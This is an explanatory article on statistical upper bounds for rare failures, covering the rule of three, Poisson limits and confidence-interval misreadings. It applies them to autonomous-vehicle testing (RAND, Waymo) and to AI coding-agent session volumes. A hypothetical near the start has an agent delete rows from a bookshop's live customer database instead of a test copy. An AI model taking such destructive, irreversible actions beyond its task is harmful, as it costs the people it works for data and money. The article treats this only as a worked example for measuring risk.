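# Statistical bounds on rare catastrophic actions by AI agents

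## How can a record without failures put an upper limit on a failure rate?

An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system that can use tools to run code, change files or call other services, whereas a plain chatbot only writes replies. Businesses let agents work on live data and running systems, where one wrong action can do irreversible damage. A long record with no such damage is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the agent never causes it or causes it too rarely for it to have appeared in the record. A statistical bound calculated from that record puts an upper limit on how often the damage could be happening.

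Statisticians call estimating a failure rate from a record without failures a zero-numerator problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats the classic examples: a surgeon with a perfect record, a vaccine trial without a major side effect, and an airline that has never had a death. The usual answer is the rule of three. If n independent trials produced no failure, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The origin of the rule seems to be unknown. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, dates the first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, though later writers mostly cite a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

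### The terms, by way of a deleted database

In a hypothetical case, a small online bookshop gives an agent access to its computers and asks it to delete old test entries from a copy of the customer database. The agent opens a settings file, which contains the address of the live database instead of the copy. It lists the tables, counts the rows and runs a command that deletes them from the live database, which was last backed up three weeks earlier.

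Each of those steps is a tool call, which is one action the agent takes through a tool. A session is the whole job, from the request to the agent's closing message, and "task" means a session unless the text gives another unit. A deployment is the setting the agent works in, including its permissions, tools, instructions and data. If a second bookshop used the same agent but only let it read the database, that would be a different deployment, and the Friday accident could not have happened there.

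The deletion was a destructive action, meaning one that deletes, overwrites or damages data, systems or assets and is costly or impossible to undo. With a backup from a minute earlier, it would have been only a nuisance. A catastrophic action is a destructive or otherwise harmful action whose loss exceeds a severity threshold stated in advance. If the shop lost $40,000 in orders and repair work, the deletion is catastrophic at a threshold of $10,000 but not at $1 million. Otherwise harmful actions include those that destroy nothing, such as a large payment to a fraudster. Below, "failure" means whichever of these events the analyst has chosen to count.

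The last term is exposure, the number of observed opportunities for failure. Exposure is the n in 3/n. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson describe n as the number of "opportunities or exposures to the risk". Miles are the natural count for cars, while the count for agents may be sessions, tool calls or irreversible actions.

### From a clean record to 3/n

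Let p be the probability that a session ends in a failure. The probability that it ends without one is then 1 − p. If every session has the same p, and no session affects another, the probability of n clean sessions in a row is that number multiplied by itself n times:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the failure rate p is 1% per session. The probability of seeing no failures is then about 37% over 100 sessions, 5% over 300, and 0.004% over 1,000. After 1,000 clean sessions, it is more reasonable to doubt that p is 1% than to believe in such luck. To turn this doubt into a bound, an analyst chooses a probability below which a clean run is considered too unlikely, usually 5%, and finds the failure rate at which the observed run has exactly that probability. That rate is the upper bound, because any higher rate would make the run even less likely.

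So the expression has to equal 0.05, and the rest is algebra:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so n × p ≈ 2.996
4. Therefore p ≈ 2.996/n, or about 3/n

This p is the zero-event bound, which is the highest failure rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with having seen no failures. The third step is the only significant approximation, and it introduces little error. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the short formula for n above 30 and notes that even at n = 20 it gives 15%, where the exact answer is 14%.

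For 1,000 clean sessions the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3% (the exact solution is 0.299%). For 1,000,000 clean sessions it is 3 in a million. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the first line. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6, so the bound becomes 4.6/n, which is 0.46% for 1,000 sessions and 4.6 in a million for 1,000,000. Going from 95% to 99% confidence therefore raises the bound by only about half, whereas lowering the bound tenfold at the same confidence takes ten times as many clean sessions.

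Testers can also use the rule to plan a test. To show that a failure rate is below some target, they need a number of failure-free trials equal to about 3 divided by the target. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark that compares how reliably agents work through different kinds of interface to a network, applies the rule to damage by AI agents. Its design calls for a few hundred runs without damage in each test condition to support a claim that the probability of damage is under 1%.

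Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons, who had begun to report series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. They collected well-known published series of appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that killed the patient or led to the loss of a limb. Their upper limits on the rate of that injury ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the series. They called it premature, even irresponsible, to declare a technique the method of choice on the basis of a single such study.

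Two upper limits are comparable only if they use the same unit of exposure. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the bookshop's agent had worked for a year before that Friday without a failure, and that its log for the year recorded 1,000 sessions, 50,000 tool calls and 200 irreversible actions. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% per session, 0.006% per tool call or 1.5% per irreversible action. The limit per tool call looks fifty times safer than the limit per session, and the limit per irreversible action looks five times worse, but all three come from the same year and amount to the same limit of three failures a year at the shop's volume of work.

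### Records that contain failures

The rule of three applies only to records without failures, but the reasoning behind it also works when there are failures. In that case, it is easier to work with the expected count μ (the Greek letter mu) than with the rate p. The expected count is the average number of failures the record would contain if the same period of work were repeated many times. For n sessions, μ = n × p.

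When failures are rare and independent, the actual count scatters around μ according to the Poisson distribution, under which the probability of exactly k failures is

e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers up to k (with 0! equal to 1). For k = 0 the expression shrinks to e^(−μ). Setting that to 0.05 gives μ = 3.00, which is the rule of three again. For a record with one failure the analyst asks how large μ could be before "one failure or none" becomes too lucky to credit. That means solving e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.05, and the answer is 4.74. Each further failure adds a term to the sum. A spreadsheet does it in one step, because the limit for k failures is half the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with 2(k + 1) degrees of freedom. The Particle Data Group (2026), a collaboration of physicists who publish the standard reference tables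 of their field, print the limits for counts up to ten, since a search for an unknown particle poses the same problem as a search for a rare accident.

Dividing a limit on the count by the exposure gives a limit on the rate. The table below illustrates this for an assumed record of 200,000 sessions.

| Failures observed | Upper 95% limit on the expected count | Observed rate per million sessions | Upper 95% limit on the rate per million sessions |
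|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 5 | 24 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 10 | 31 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 15 | 39 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 20 | 46 |
| 7 | 13.1 | 35 | 66 |

The first failure raises the limit by only a little over half, from 3.0 to 4.7 expected failures, because a clean record was already compatible with a rate at which one failure would be expected. As failures accumulate, the limit also gets closer to the observed rate, going from nearly five times that rate at one failure to less than twice at seven.

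A record with failures also gives a lower limit on the rate, which a clean record cannot. For seven failures, the Particle Data Group gives an expected count of at least 3.29, again at 95% confidence. Together with the upper limit, this puts the rate in the assumed record between about 16 and 66 per million. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the two form a 90% confidence interval.

Nothing in this requires separate trials. The exposure can be hours or miles, and the same division gives failures per hour or per mile.

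### What the 95% refers to

If many analysts each used the method above to compute an upper limit from a different agent's record, the agent's true failure rate would be at or below the limit in at least 95% of cases. The 95% describes only how often the procedure succeeds over many uses, which statisticians call its coverage.

The limit is correct at least 95% of the time, rather than exactly 95%, because failures come in whole numbers. The lowest limit the procedure can produce is 3/n, for a record without failures. If an agent's true rate is below 3/n, every possible limit is above it, so the limit is always correct. If the true rate is slightly higher than 3/n, the limit is wrong only when the record has no failures, which at that rate has just under a 5% chance of happening. The limit is therefore too low only when an agent has had fewer failures than its true rate would usually produce,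 and the record alone can't show whether that has happened.

A clean record does not by itself imply a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call the assumption that it does the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy. They quote Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals in the 1930s, on whether the probability still applies once the sample is drawn and the limits are known: "The answer is obviously in the negative." Their counterexample is a procedure that estimates an average from two measurements. If the first measurement is larger, the procedure gives an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity; otherwise it gives an empty interval. It is right half the time, so it is a valid 50% procedure, but anyone who sees the interval knows whether it contains the average. The rule of three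 is far more sensible, but its 95% also describes how often the method is right across many samples, not the probability that it is right for a particular record.

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of studies that tested how people interpret such figures, found that misreading them is normal, even among people with long experience and good training. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list the common errors, and two more of them matter for zero-event bounds. One is to think that the data alone have refuted every value outside the interval, when excluding those values also depends on all the assumptions of the method and an arbitrary 5% cut-off. The other is to read the interval as a forecast of what the next study will find. A million sessions without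 a failure gives an upper bound of 3 in a million, but if the true rate were exactly at that bound, the next million sessions would bring four or more failures about one time in three.

Bayes' rule can give a probability for the failure rate itself, but it needs a prior distribution, which states how plausible each rate was before anyone looked at the record. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible and gives a 95% limit of about 3/(n + 1). When n is reasonably large, this is almost the same as the earlier limit, so people who misread that limit as a probability statement about the rate often still get the right number. Their reading hides a strange assumption, however, because a uniform prior puts half its weight on failure rates above 50%, as Winkler and colleagues point out.

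An X-ray contrast dye illustrates how much the choice of prior matters. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and doctors have given a new one to 167 patients without a reaction. The rule of three and the uniform prior both give an upper 95% limit of 1.8%. Other priors that statisticians also regard as neutral give lower limits, in the extreme case almost zero. If one instead assumes beforehand that the new dye is probably about as risky as the old and very probably less than five times as risky, the limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit. Much of that reduction comes from the assumption, which already put the limit at 0.75% before any of the 167 patients received the dye. A prior of this kind is justified only to the extent that the new case resembles the old one.

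### Why the bound is not an estimate

For a clean record, the bound depends only on n. After 1,000 clean sessions, an agent that could never delete a database and an agent that deletes one in every 10,000 sessions get the same upper bound of 0.3%. The second agent has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 sessions without a deletion. A high bound may therefore just reflect a short record. Eypasch and colleagues similarly warn surgeons that a higher limit for a small series than for a large one does not mean that patients in the small series were in more danger.

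The upper bound is not the best guess at the rate. The rate most compatible with a clean record is zero, but that is useless as an estimate when we know the event is possible. For n trials without a failure, Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5n), which approximates the value that keeps the largest expected error as small as possible. For a hospital with 50 patients and no preventable deaths after a change in treatment, this gives 0.8%, while the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6%. For a million clean sessions, the estimate would be 0.4 in a million and the bound 3 in a million. In both cases the bound is seven and a half times the estimate. The estimate depends on their choice of what to minimise, and another reasonable criterion would give a different figure, but this ratio fairly indicates how much the bound differs from a defensible estimate.

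Using the upper bound as an estimate can make a rare event look more common than it is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes an example from drug regulation, where official guidance favours the rule of three for assigning a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. A side effect that no trial participant had can then be placed in too high a frequency class because the trials were small.

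The upper bound is not always the cautious choice. The newborn daughter of Smith, one of the three statisticians, was the first child to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she was ill depends on the test's false alarm rate, and the record contained no false alarms. The rule of three puts that rate at no more than 3/13,000. With that value and a disorder that affects one child in 250,000, the probability that she was ill is about 2%. But a higher false alarm rate makes illness a less likely explanation of the positive result, so the upper bound is the optimistic assumption here. Winkler and colleagues reached about 5% with a prior that drew on medical experts' knowledge of the test. They advise using the whole range of plausible rates in a decision rather than a single worst case. Quigley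 and colleagues add that pessimism compounds when someone combines several such bounds, so the result is far more pessimistic than the 5% level used for each one.

### The conditions behind the formula

The figure 3/n depends only on n, so it is the same whether or not the assumptions behind it hold. Greenland and colleagues stress that these assumptions include how people collected the data and how they chose which results to present. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise drug trials, advises readers of any report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The Particle Data Group warn that coverage can fall below the stated 95% if an experimenter looks at the data before deciding whether to report an upper limit or a two-sided interval.

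For an agent's record, the formula needs five conditions.

1. The trials are independent, so that a failure in one session makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. If failures tend to come together, n sessions carry less information than n independent ones, and the true bound is higher than 3/n.
2. The rate is constant across the record. If it varies, the bound holds only for the average over the sessions observed, and the rate in the riskiest of them may lie far above it.
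3. The people who keep the record see every failure. If they miss some, the formula limits the rate of failures that they would notice, which is lower than the rate of failures.
4. Future trials are like past ones. If they are not, the bound remains a statement about the past and sets no limit on what comes next.
5. The analyst fixed the definition of failure before looking at the record. If the definition can shift afterwards, an awkward event can drop out of the count, and the 95% no longer describes how often the procedure succeeds.

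## Why could test driving not prove automated vehicles safe?

By 2016, Google's automated test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009 and had been in 11 crashes, two with injuries and none fatal. That year, *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, estimated how many miles such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. For deaths, it was far more than any test fleet of the time could drive.

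### From a death rate to 275 million miles

Human drivers set the benchmark. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads while Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles, which comes to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, the zero-event bound turns this rate into a distance, and the size of the fleet turns the distance into years:

1. 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 0.0000000109 deaths per mile.
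2. At 95% confidence, the failure-free distance needed is 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles.
3. A fleet of 100 cars that drives day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 100 × 24 × 365 × 25 = 21.9 million miles a year.
4. 275 million / 21.9 million is about 12.5 years.

Google had 55 cars at the time, and every known fleet had fewer than 100. By the same rule, Google's 1.3 million miles without a death gave an upper limit of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 210 times the human rate.

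The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, because the upper limit on the expected number of deaths would rise from 3.0 to 4.7. A fleet whose true death rate was a fifth below the human rate would also probably fail the test, since it would have only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

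### Why measuring a rate takes billions of miles

The zero-event bound can only show that cars are no worse than some benchmark. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to estimate the failure rate with a set precision and to show that it is lower than the human rate. The table gives their results at 95% confidence, with the time their 100 cars would need.

| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
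|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no failures, that the rate is at most the human rate | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show a 20% improvement on the human rate | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

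Estimating a failure rate requires observing failures, and counts of rare events are noisy. If a fleet has had x deaths, the standard deviation of that count is about √x, so the relative error shrinks only as 1/√x. At 95% confidence the margin of error is 1.96/√x, which falls to 20% when x is 96. A fleet with the human death rate would average three deaths over the 275 million miles of the clean record. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires enough miles to average 96 deaths, which is 32 times as far.

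Showing an improvement is harder still, because the difference between the two death rates has to be larger than chance would easily explain. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a fleet that is 20% safer would cause about 99. That gap of 25 deaths is two and a half times the typical chance variation of about 10. Over that distance, a fleet no better than human drivers would pass the test by luck only 5% of the time, and a fleet that was 20% safer would pass 80% of the time. If the tester accepts a 50% chance that the safer fleet passes, 5 billion miles are enough. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, nearly 10,000 years of driving for the 100 cars, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

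These figures depend on a fixed, known fatality rate for human drivers, but that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. In the journal version of the report, Kalra and Paddock add that the test would take years and developers would keep improving the cars during it, so even more miles might be necessary.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the same argument about software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, more than twenty years before RAND applied it to cars. The paper dealt with programs such as flight controls, where the targets ranged from about one failure in ten million hours to one in a billion. To support the stricter target at 95% confidence, one computer would have to run without failure for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000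 years, and a thousand computers running in parallel would need about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid the testing. One was to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, but they found that this also required an excessive amount of testing. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine their outputs by vote, so that a mistake in one version would do no harm. The very low failure rates claimed for this method depend on the versions failing independently. Experiments had already found that separate teams make some of the same mistakes, and measuring how rarely two versions fail together would take as much testing as the original problem.

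Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An assessor who starts with no information about a system and watches it run for some time without failing should give it only even odds of surviving another period of the same length. A year without a failure therefore gives almost no support for a claim about the next 100,000 years. Strong evidence from before the test can improve the odds, but much of the confidence then comes from that evidence rather than from the test.

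The target for cars is easier. At RAND's average speed of 25 miles per hour, human drivers have about one fatality per 3.7 million hours of driving, which is about 270 times the rate of one per billion hours. A large enough fleet can eventually accumulate the required hours, so the only uncertainty is how long that would take.

### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so testing based on crashes would take far fewer miles, as the last column of the table shows. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. He read a distance of about 1 million miles off RAND's graph, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. RAND's figure for reported crashes is 1.6 million miles, but the difference hardly weakens his point. A more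 serious problem is that automated cars do crash, as Google's already had, so the zero-event row of the table is of little use here. The lower rows give distances of 51 to 65 million miles, which is still less than a hundredth of the distance for deaths.

To get from crashes to deaths, one more number is necessary:

deaths per mile = crashes per mile × deaths per crash

The fleet's record gives the crash rate, but the number of deaths per crash has to come from human driving, where there is about one death for every 174 reported crashes. Bishop applied this ratio to driverless cars because they will still have seat belts and airbags, which stop many crashes from becoming fatal. That is reasonable for people inside the car, but seat belts and airbags don't protect pedestrians. The argument also assumes that driverless cars' crashes are, on average, no deadlier than those of human drivers.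 If a fleet crashed 68% less often but its crashes were more than about three times as deadly, more people would die.

Automated cars can also fail in ways that the human ratio doesn't cover. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, describes an accident involving a car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian, probably making the injuries worse. Past crashes between human drivers are a poor guide to how often an automated car would do this.

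Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless crashes in US federal reports with a national sample of human ones and found direct evidence that the mix differs. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between a fifth and just over half as large, depending on how strictly the analysis defined a reportable crash. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were also much less common among driverless crashes. A language model sorted the crash descriptions into types, and it was right about 74% of the time where other data allowed a check. Correcting for those errors strengthens the single-vehicle result, while the result for turning crashes depends more on the model's sorting.

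Jang also found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes, against 66% of the human ones. About half of the driverless cars had nobody in them, which makes an injury less likely even if the crash is equally severe. Someone was hurt in 14% of the crashes in which the driverless car was empty and 44% of those in which it carried a passenger. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes, although trips with passengers may also differ in route, time of day and speed. If a fleet spent less time driving empty, its injuries per crash could rise even if it drove no worse.

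Airbags offer a partial check because they go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, has had 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reduction for injuries is also 82%, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the improvement. But an airbag deployment is far less serious than a death, so the last step of Bishop's argument remains an assumption.

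### Where the count stands

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, within 4 million miles of RAND's figure. Waymo reported in June that the total was just over 220 million at the end of March. In an earlier update, it said its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet takes under six weeks to drive as far as RAND's 100 cars would have driven in a year.

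Kalra and Paddock had called it impossible to drive such distances before selling the technology to the public. Waymo's record is consistent with that claim, because the company drove most of its miles as a commercial taxi service. Waymo decides whether to release new versions using a safety case, a structured argument that draws on tests and other evidence, and later checks those decisions against the crash record.

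The table shows Waymo's own comparison of its vehicles with human drivers on city streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Each rate is the number of vehicles in such crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
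| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Death | no separate figure | no separate figure | not yet measurable |

The first three differences are statistically clear, even for the rarest of these outcomes. Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three observed events, the upper 95% limit on the expected number is 7.8, or about 13% of the human figure.

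The evidence is weaker when Waymo breaks it down by city or type of crash. In Atlanta, the fleet had driven only 8.6 million miles, over which human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 crashes with a serious injury or death. The fleet has had none, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of the same result. Head-on crashes that set off an airbag are also too few for a clear result, with 9 against an expected 13. The difference is much larger for collisions at intersections, with 12 against an expected 241.

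Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it counts deaths and serious injuries together. Pooling also helps because a count of serious injuries alone would make a car look safer if its worst crashes killed people instead of injuring them. But if most crashes in the pooled category are not fatal, the total can fall sharply even if deaths fall only slightly or not at all.

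Figures from Teoh and colleagues show that Waymo had driven too few miles by the end of 2024 to establish whether its fatal crash rate was lower than that of human drivers. In the areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in that time and had no fatal crashes. A fleet with the human rate would have had 1.1 fatal crashes on average over that distance, and a one-in-three chance of having none. The zero-event bound on Waymo's rate is 6 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate.

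As an illustration, if the same human rate applied to all 271.3 million miles, the expected number of fatal crashes would be about six. If Waymo cars had been in one or none, the probability of so low a count at the human rate would be under 2%, and the improvement would be fairly clear. With two, the probability would be 6%, which is above the usual 5% cut-off. A single crash, perhaps one in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo car, could therefore decide whether the improvement was statistically significant.

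The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles, far fewer than Waymo's current data. According to Waymo, whose researchers wrote the paper, its cars had 96% fewer intersection crashes with injuries than human drivers, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

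The IIHS preprint is useful because its authors don't work for Waymo and used a different method. They read the description of every reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They found 64 such crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The rate for injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own result. The reduction in crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and there was none in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

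### What made the problem tractable

Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers first required a common unit of exposure. Government statistics and car fleets both record miles, so their failure rates are comparable, but it is easy to use the wrong human rate. Waymo points out that US drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the 3.3. Compared with the 1.9, which is also RAND's benchmark for crashes, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would seem to crash nearly 1.8 times as often.

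Calculating a crash rate requires knowing how many miles the vehicles drove. Teoh and colleagues identified 50 crashes of Cruise vehicles that a person would probably or possibly have reported to the police, but Cruise didn't publish enough mileage data for them to tell whether 50 was high or low. Of the companies in their data, only Waymo published enough, and no national rule required companies to do so.

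Crashes are also visible to outsiders, and companies have to report them. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, at first even for very minor contact. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 of these reports. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents, of which 736 were genuine crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged 159 of these serious enough to compare with police records. They could be more confident that the record of deaths was complete, because they assumed the press would have noticed any fatal crash that a company failed to report.

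Human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo corrects the human injury rate for this, but not the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries. If some of those crashes also go unreported, the true reductions are larger than the table shows.

Finally, researchers could compare automated vehicles with human drivers, whose crash rate is known very precisely. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's 64 crashes with about 900,000 human ones, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty came from Waymo's count. Choosing the benchmark still involves judgement. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a fleet that beats it isn't necessarily safe. The choice also affects how much evidence is necessary. RAND used the rate of deaths on all US roads, for which the zero-event test takes about 275 million miles. The human rate in Waymo's areas, which counts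 vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets, is about twice as high, so the test takes about 136 million miles.

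## How tight a bound could today's volume of agent tasks give?

AI agents build up a record much faster than cars do. In the first week of June 2026, people in the United States ran at least 13.5 million sessions with the coding agent in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, and the agent made 774.7 million tool calls. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts from Microsoft's usage records. If no session that week contained a catastrophic action, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of 2.2 in 10 million per session, or 3.9 in a billion per tool call.

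These are ideal bounds, because they assume a complete search of the week and sessions that fail independently.

### What the Copilot records cover

Liu and colleagues studied the traffic to help engineers run the servers behind coding agents more efficiently. Their data cover 3.2 million users of two code editors, Visual Studio and VS Code. They worked with a sample and don't give the sampling rate, so the full traffic was larger by an unknown factor.

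If the sample is random, a bound from it also holds for the rest of the traffic, but the rest could still have included catastrophic actions. Suppose the sample contained a tenth of all sessions. At a rate of 2.2 in 10 million, the other 121.5 million sessions would have had 27 catastrophic actions on average that week.

The counts also don't quite match. Dividing tool calls by sessions gives 57 calls per session, but the paper's summary gives an average of 44. Liu and colleagues used a smaller subset of the data for their detailed statistics than for the totals, which may explain the gap. With 44 calls per session, the bound per tool call would be 5.1 in a billion instead of 3.9.

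More seriously, nobody can tell from these records whether the week was free of catastrophic actions. For each tool call, they contain the time, the duration, the name of the tool and whether the call succeeded. To protect users' privacy, Microsoft collected no prompts, commands or outputs. A call counts as a failure if it returned an error. About a quarter of terminal commands did, and most such errors damage nothing. If the bookshop's agent had run in Copilot, the command that emptied the live database would have been recorded as a success.

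Researchers could search a smaller record, *AgentLogs* (2026), which contains 635,886 sessions on 40,565 popular software projects. Nearly all the sessions are by a version of Copilot's agent that runs on GitHub's own platform. The dataset includes 28.5 million tool calls with their arguments and results, and it keeps sessions that ended in an error. If a thorough search found no catastrophic action, the bound would be 4.7 in a million sessions. That is 21 times looser than the ideal bound from the Copilot week, which assumes without a search that no catastrophic action occurred.

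For other agents, most published figures are user counts. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) in March that its coding agent Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users. By early June it had more than 5 million, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). If each of them ran about four sessions a week, the average for Copilot users in the sample, Codex would add about 21 million sessions a week. The bound from the two agents together would then be about 0.9 in 10 million. This is a rough illustration, because the two products may have very different users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026, but the total number of sessions in that period was presumably much larger.

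### How long would tighter bounds take?

The table shows how many clean sessions each bound requires and how long Copilot would need to run them at 13.5 million a week.

| Upper 95% limit on the rate per session | Clean sessions needed | Time at June 2026 traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.6 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 2.2 weeks |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 5 months |
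| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.3 years |

These times are very short compared with those in vehicle testing. RAND's 100 cars would have needed 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and Copilot's agent makes nearly three times that many tool calls in a week. A tool call isn't equivalent to a mile, so this only compares how quickly the trials accumulate.

At 13.5 million sessions a week, even a low rate can mean several catastrophic actions a week. A rate of one in a million would mean 13 or 14. The bound from a full week with no catastrophic actions observed, 2.2 in 10 million, still allows three a week, or about 156 a year.

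### Sessions, tool calls or irreversible actions?

The same incident-free week gives very different bounds depending on the unit counted. The number of terminal commands in the table is calculated from their 17% share of tool calls. The last row is an illustration that uses a figure from Anthropic.

| Unit of exposure | Number in the week | Upper 95% limit per billion units |
|---|---|---|
| User active that week | 3.2 million | 940 |
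| Session | 13.5 million | 220 |
| User request, with all the work that follows from it | 95.1 million | 32 |
| Terminal command | 132 million | 23 |
| Tool call | 774.7 million | 3.9 |
| Irreversible action (assumed to be 0.8% of tool calls) | 6.2 million | 480 |

As with the bookshop's log, every row represents the same three events, so the choice of unit matters only when someone applies the bound to a different kind of work. If a company plans 1,000 sessions with 400 tool calls each, the limit per session gives at most 0.0002 expected catastrophic actions, while the limit per tool call gives at most 0.0015, seven times as many. The two would agree only if the company's sessions had as many tool calls as Copilot's average session.

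The median Copilot session has 13 tool calls, but one in ten has more than 111. In 7.8% of sessions, the conversation grew so long that the agent had to replace the older part with a summary, and these sessions account for 39% of all tool calls. There are about 1.05 million of them, which alone support a bound of 2.8 in a million, 13 times looser than the bound for all sessions. If long sessions are riskier than short ones, a bound on the average risk per session could be far too low for them.

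Datasets also define their units differently. In *TraceLab* (2026), another study of coding agents, a step is one call to the language model plus any tool calls it leads to. Liu and colleagues count the model call and each tool call as separate steps. The Copilot week contains about 760 million steps by TraceLab's definition and about 1.5 billion by Liu and colleagues', so the limit per step would differ by about a factor of two for the same work. The definition of a session also varies. A Copilot session contains three user requests at the median, and users sometimes return to one the next day. In *AgentLogs*, a session is one run of the agent, and a task takes 1.75 sessions on average.

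The best unit to count as a trial is the one whose failure rate varies least across kinds of work. Copilot's agent uses 35% of its tool calls to read files, which can't delete anything, and it calls no tools in a fifth of users' requests. Counting these as trials makes the record look longer without adding opportunities for damage. Terminal commands are a better unit because they can delete files or databases, but many only run a test or list a folder. In principle, an analyst should count irreversible actions.

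### How many actions are irreversible?

Anthropic tried to measure this share in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. Claude then classified each call after reading it along with the system's instructions and the conversation up to that point. It judged about 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) irreversible. One of Anthropic's examples is an email to a customer, so an irreversible action need not be destructive or even a mistake.

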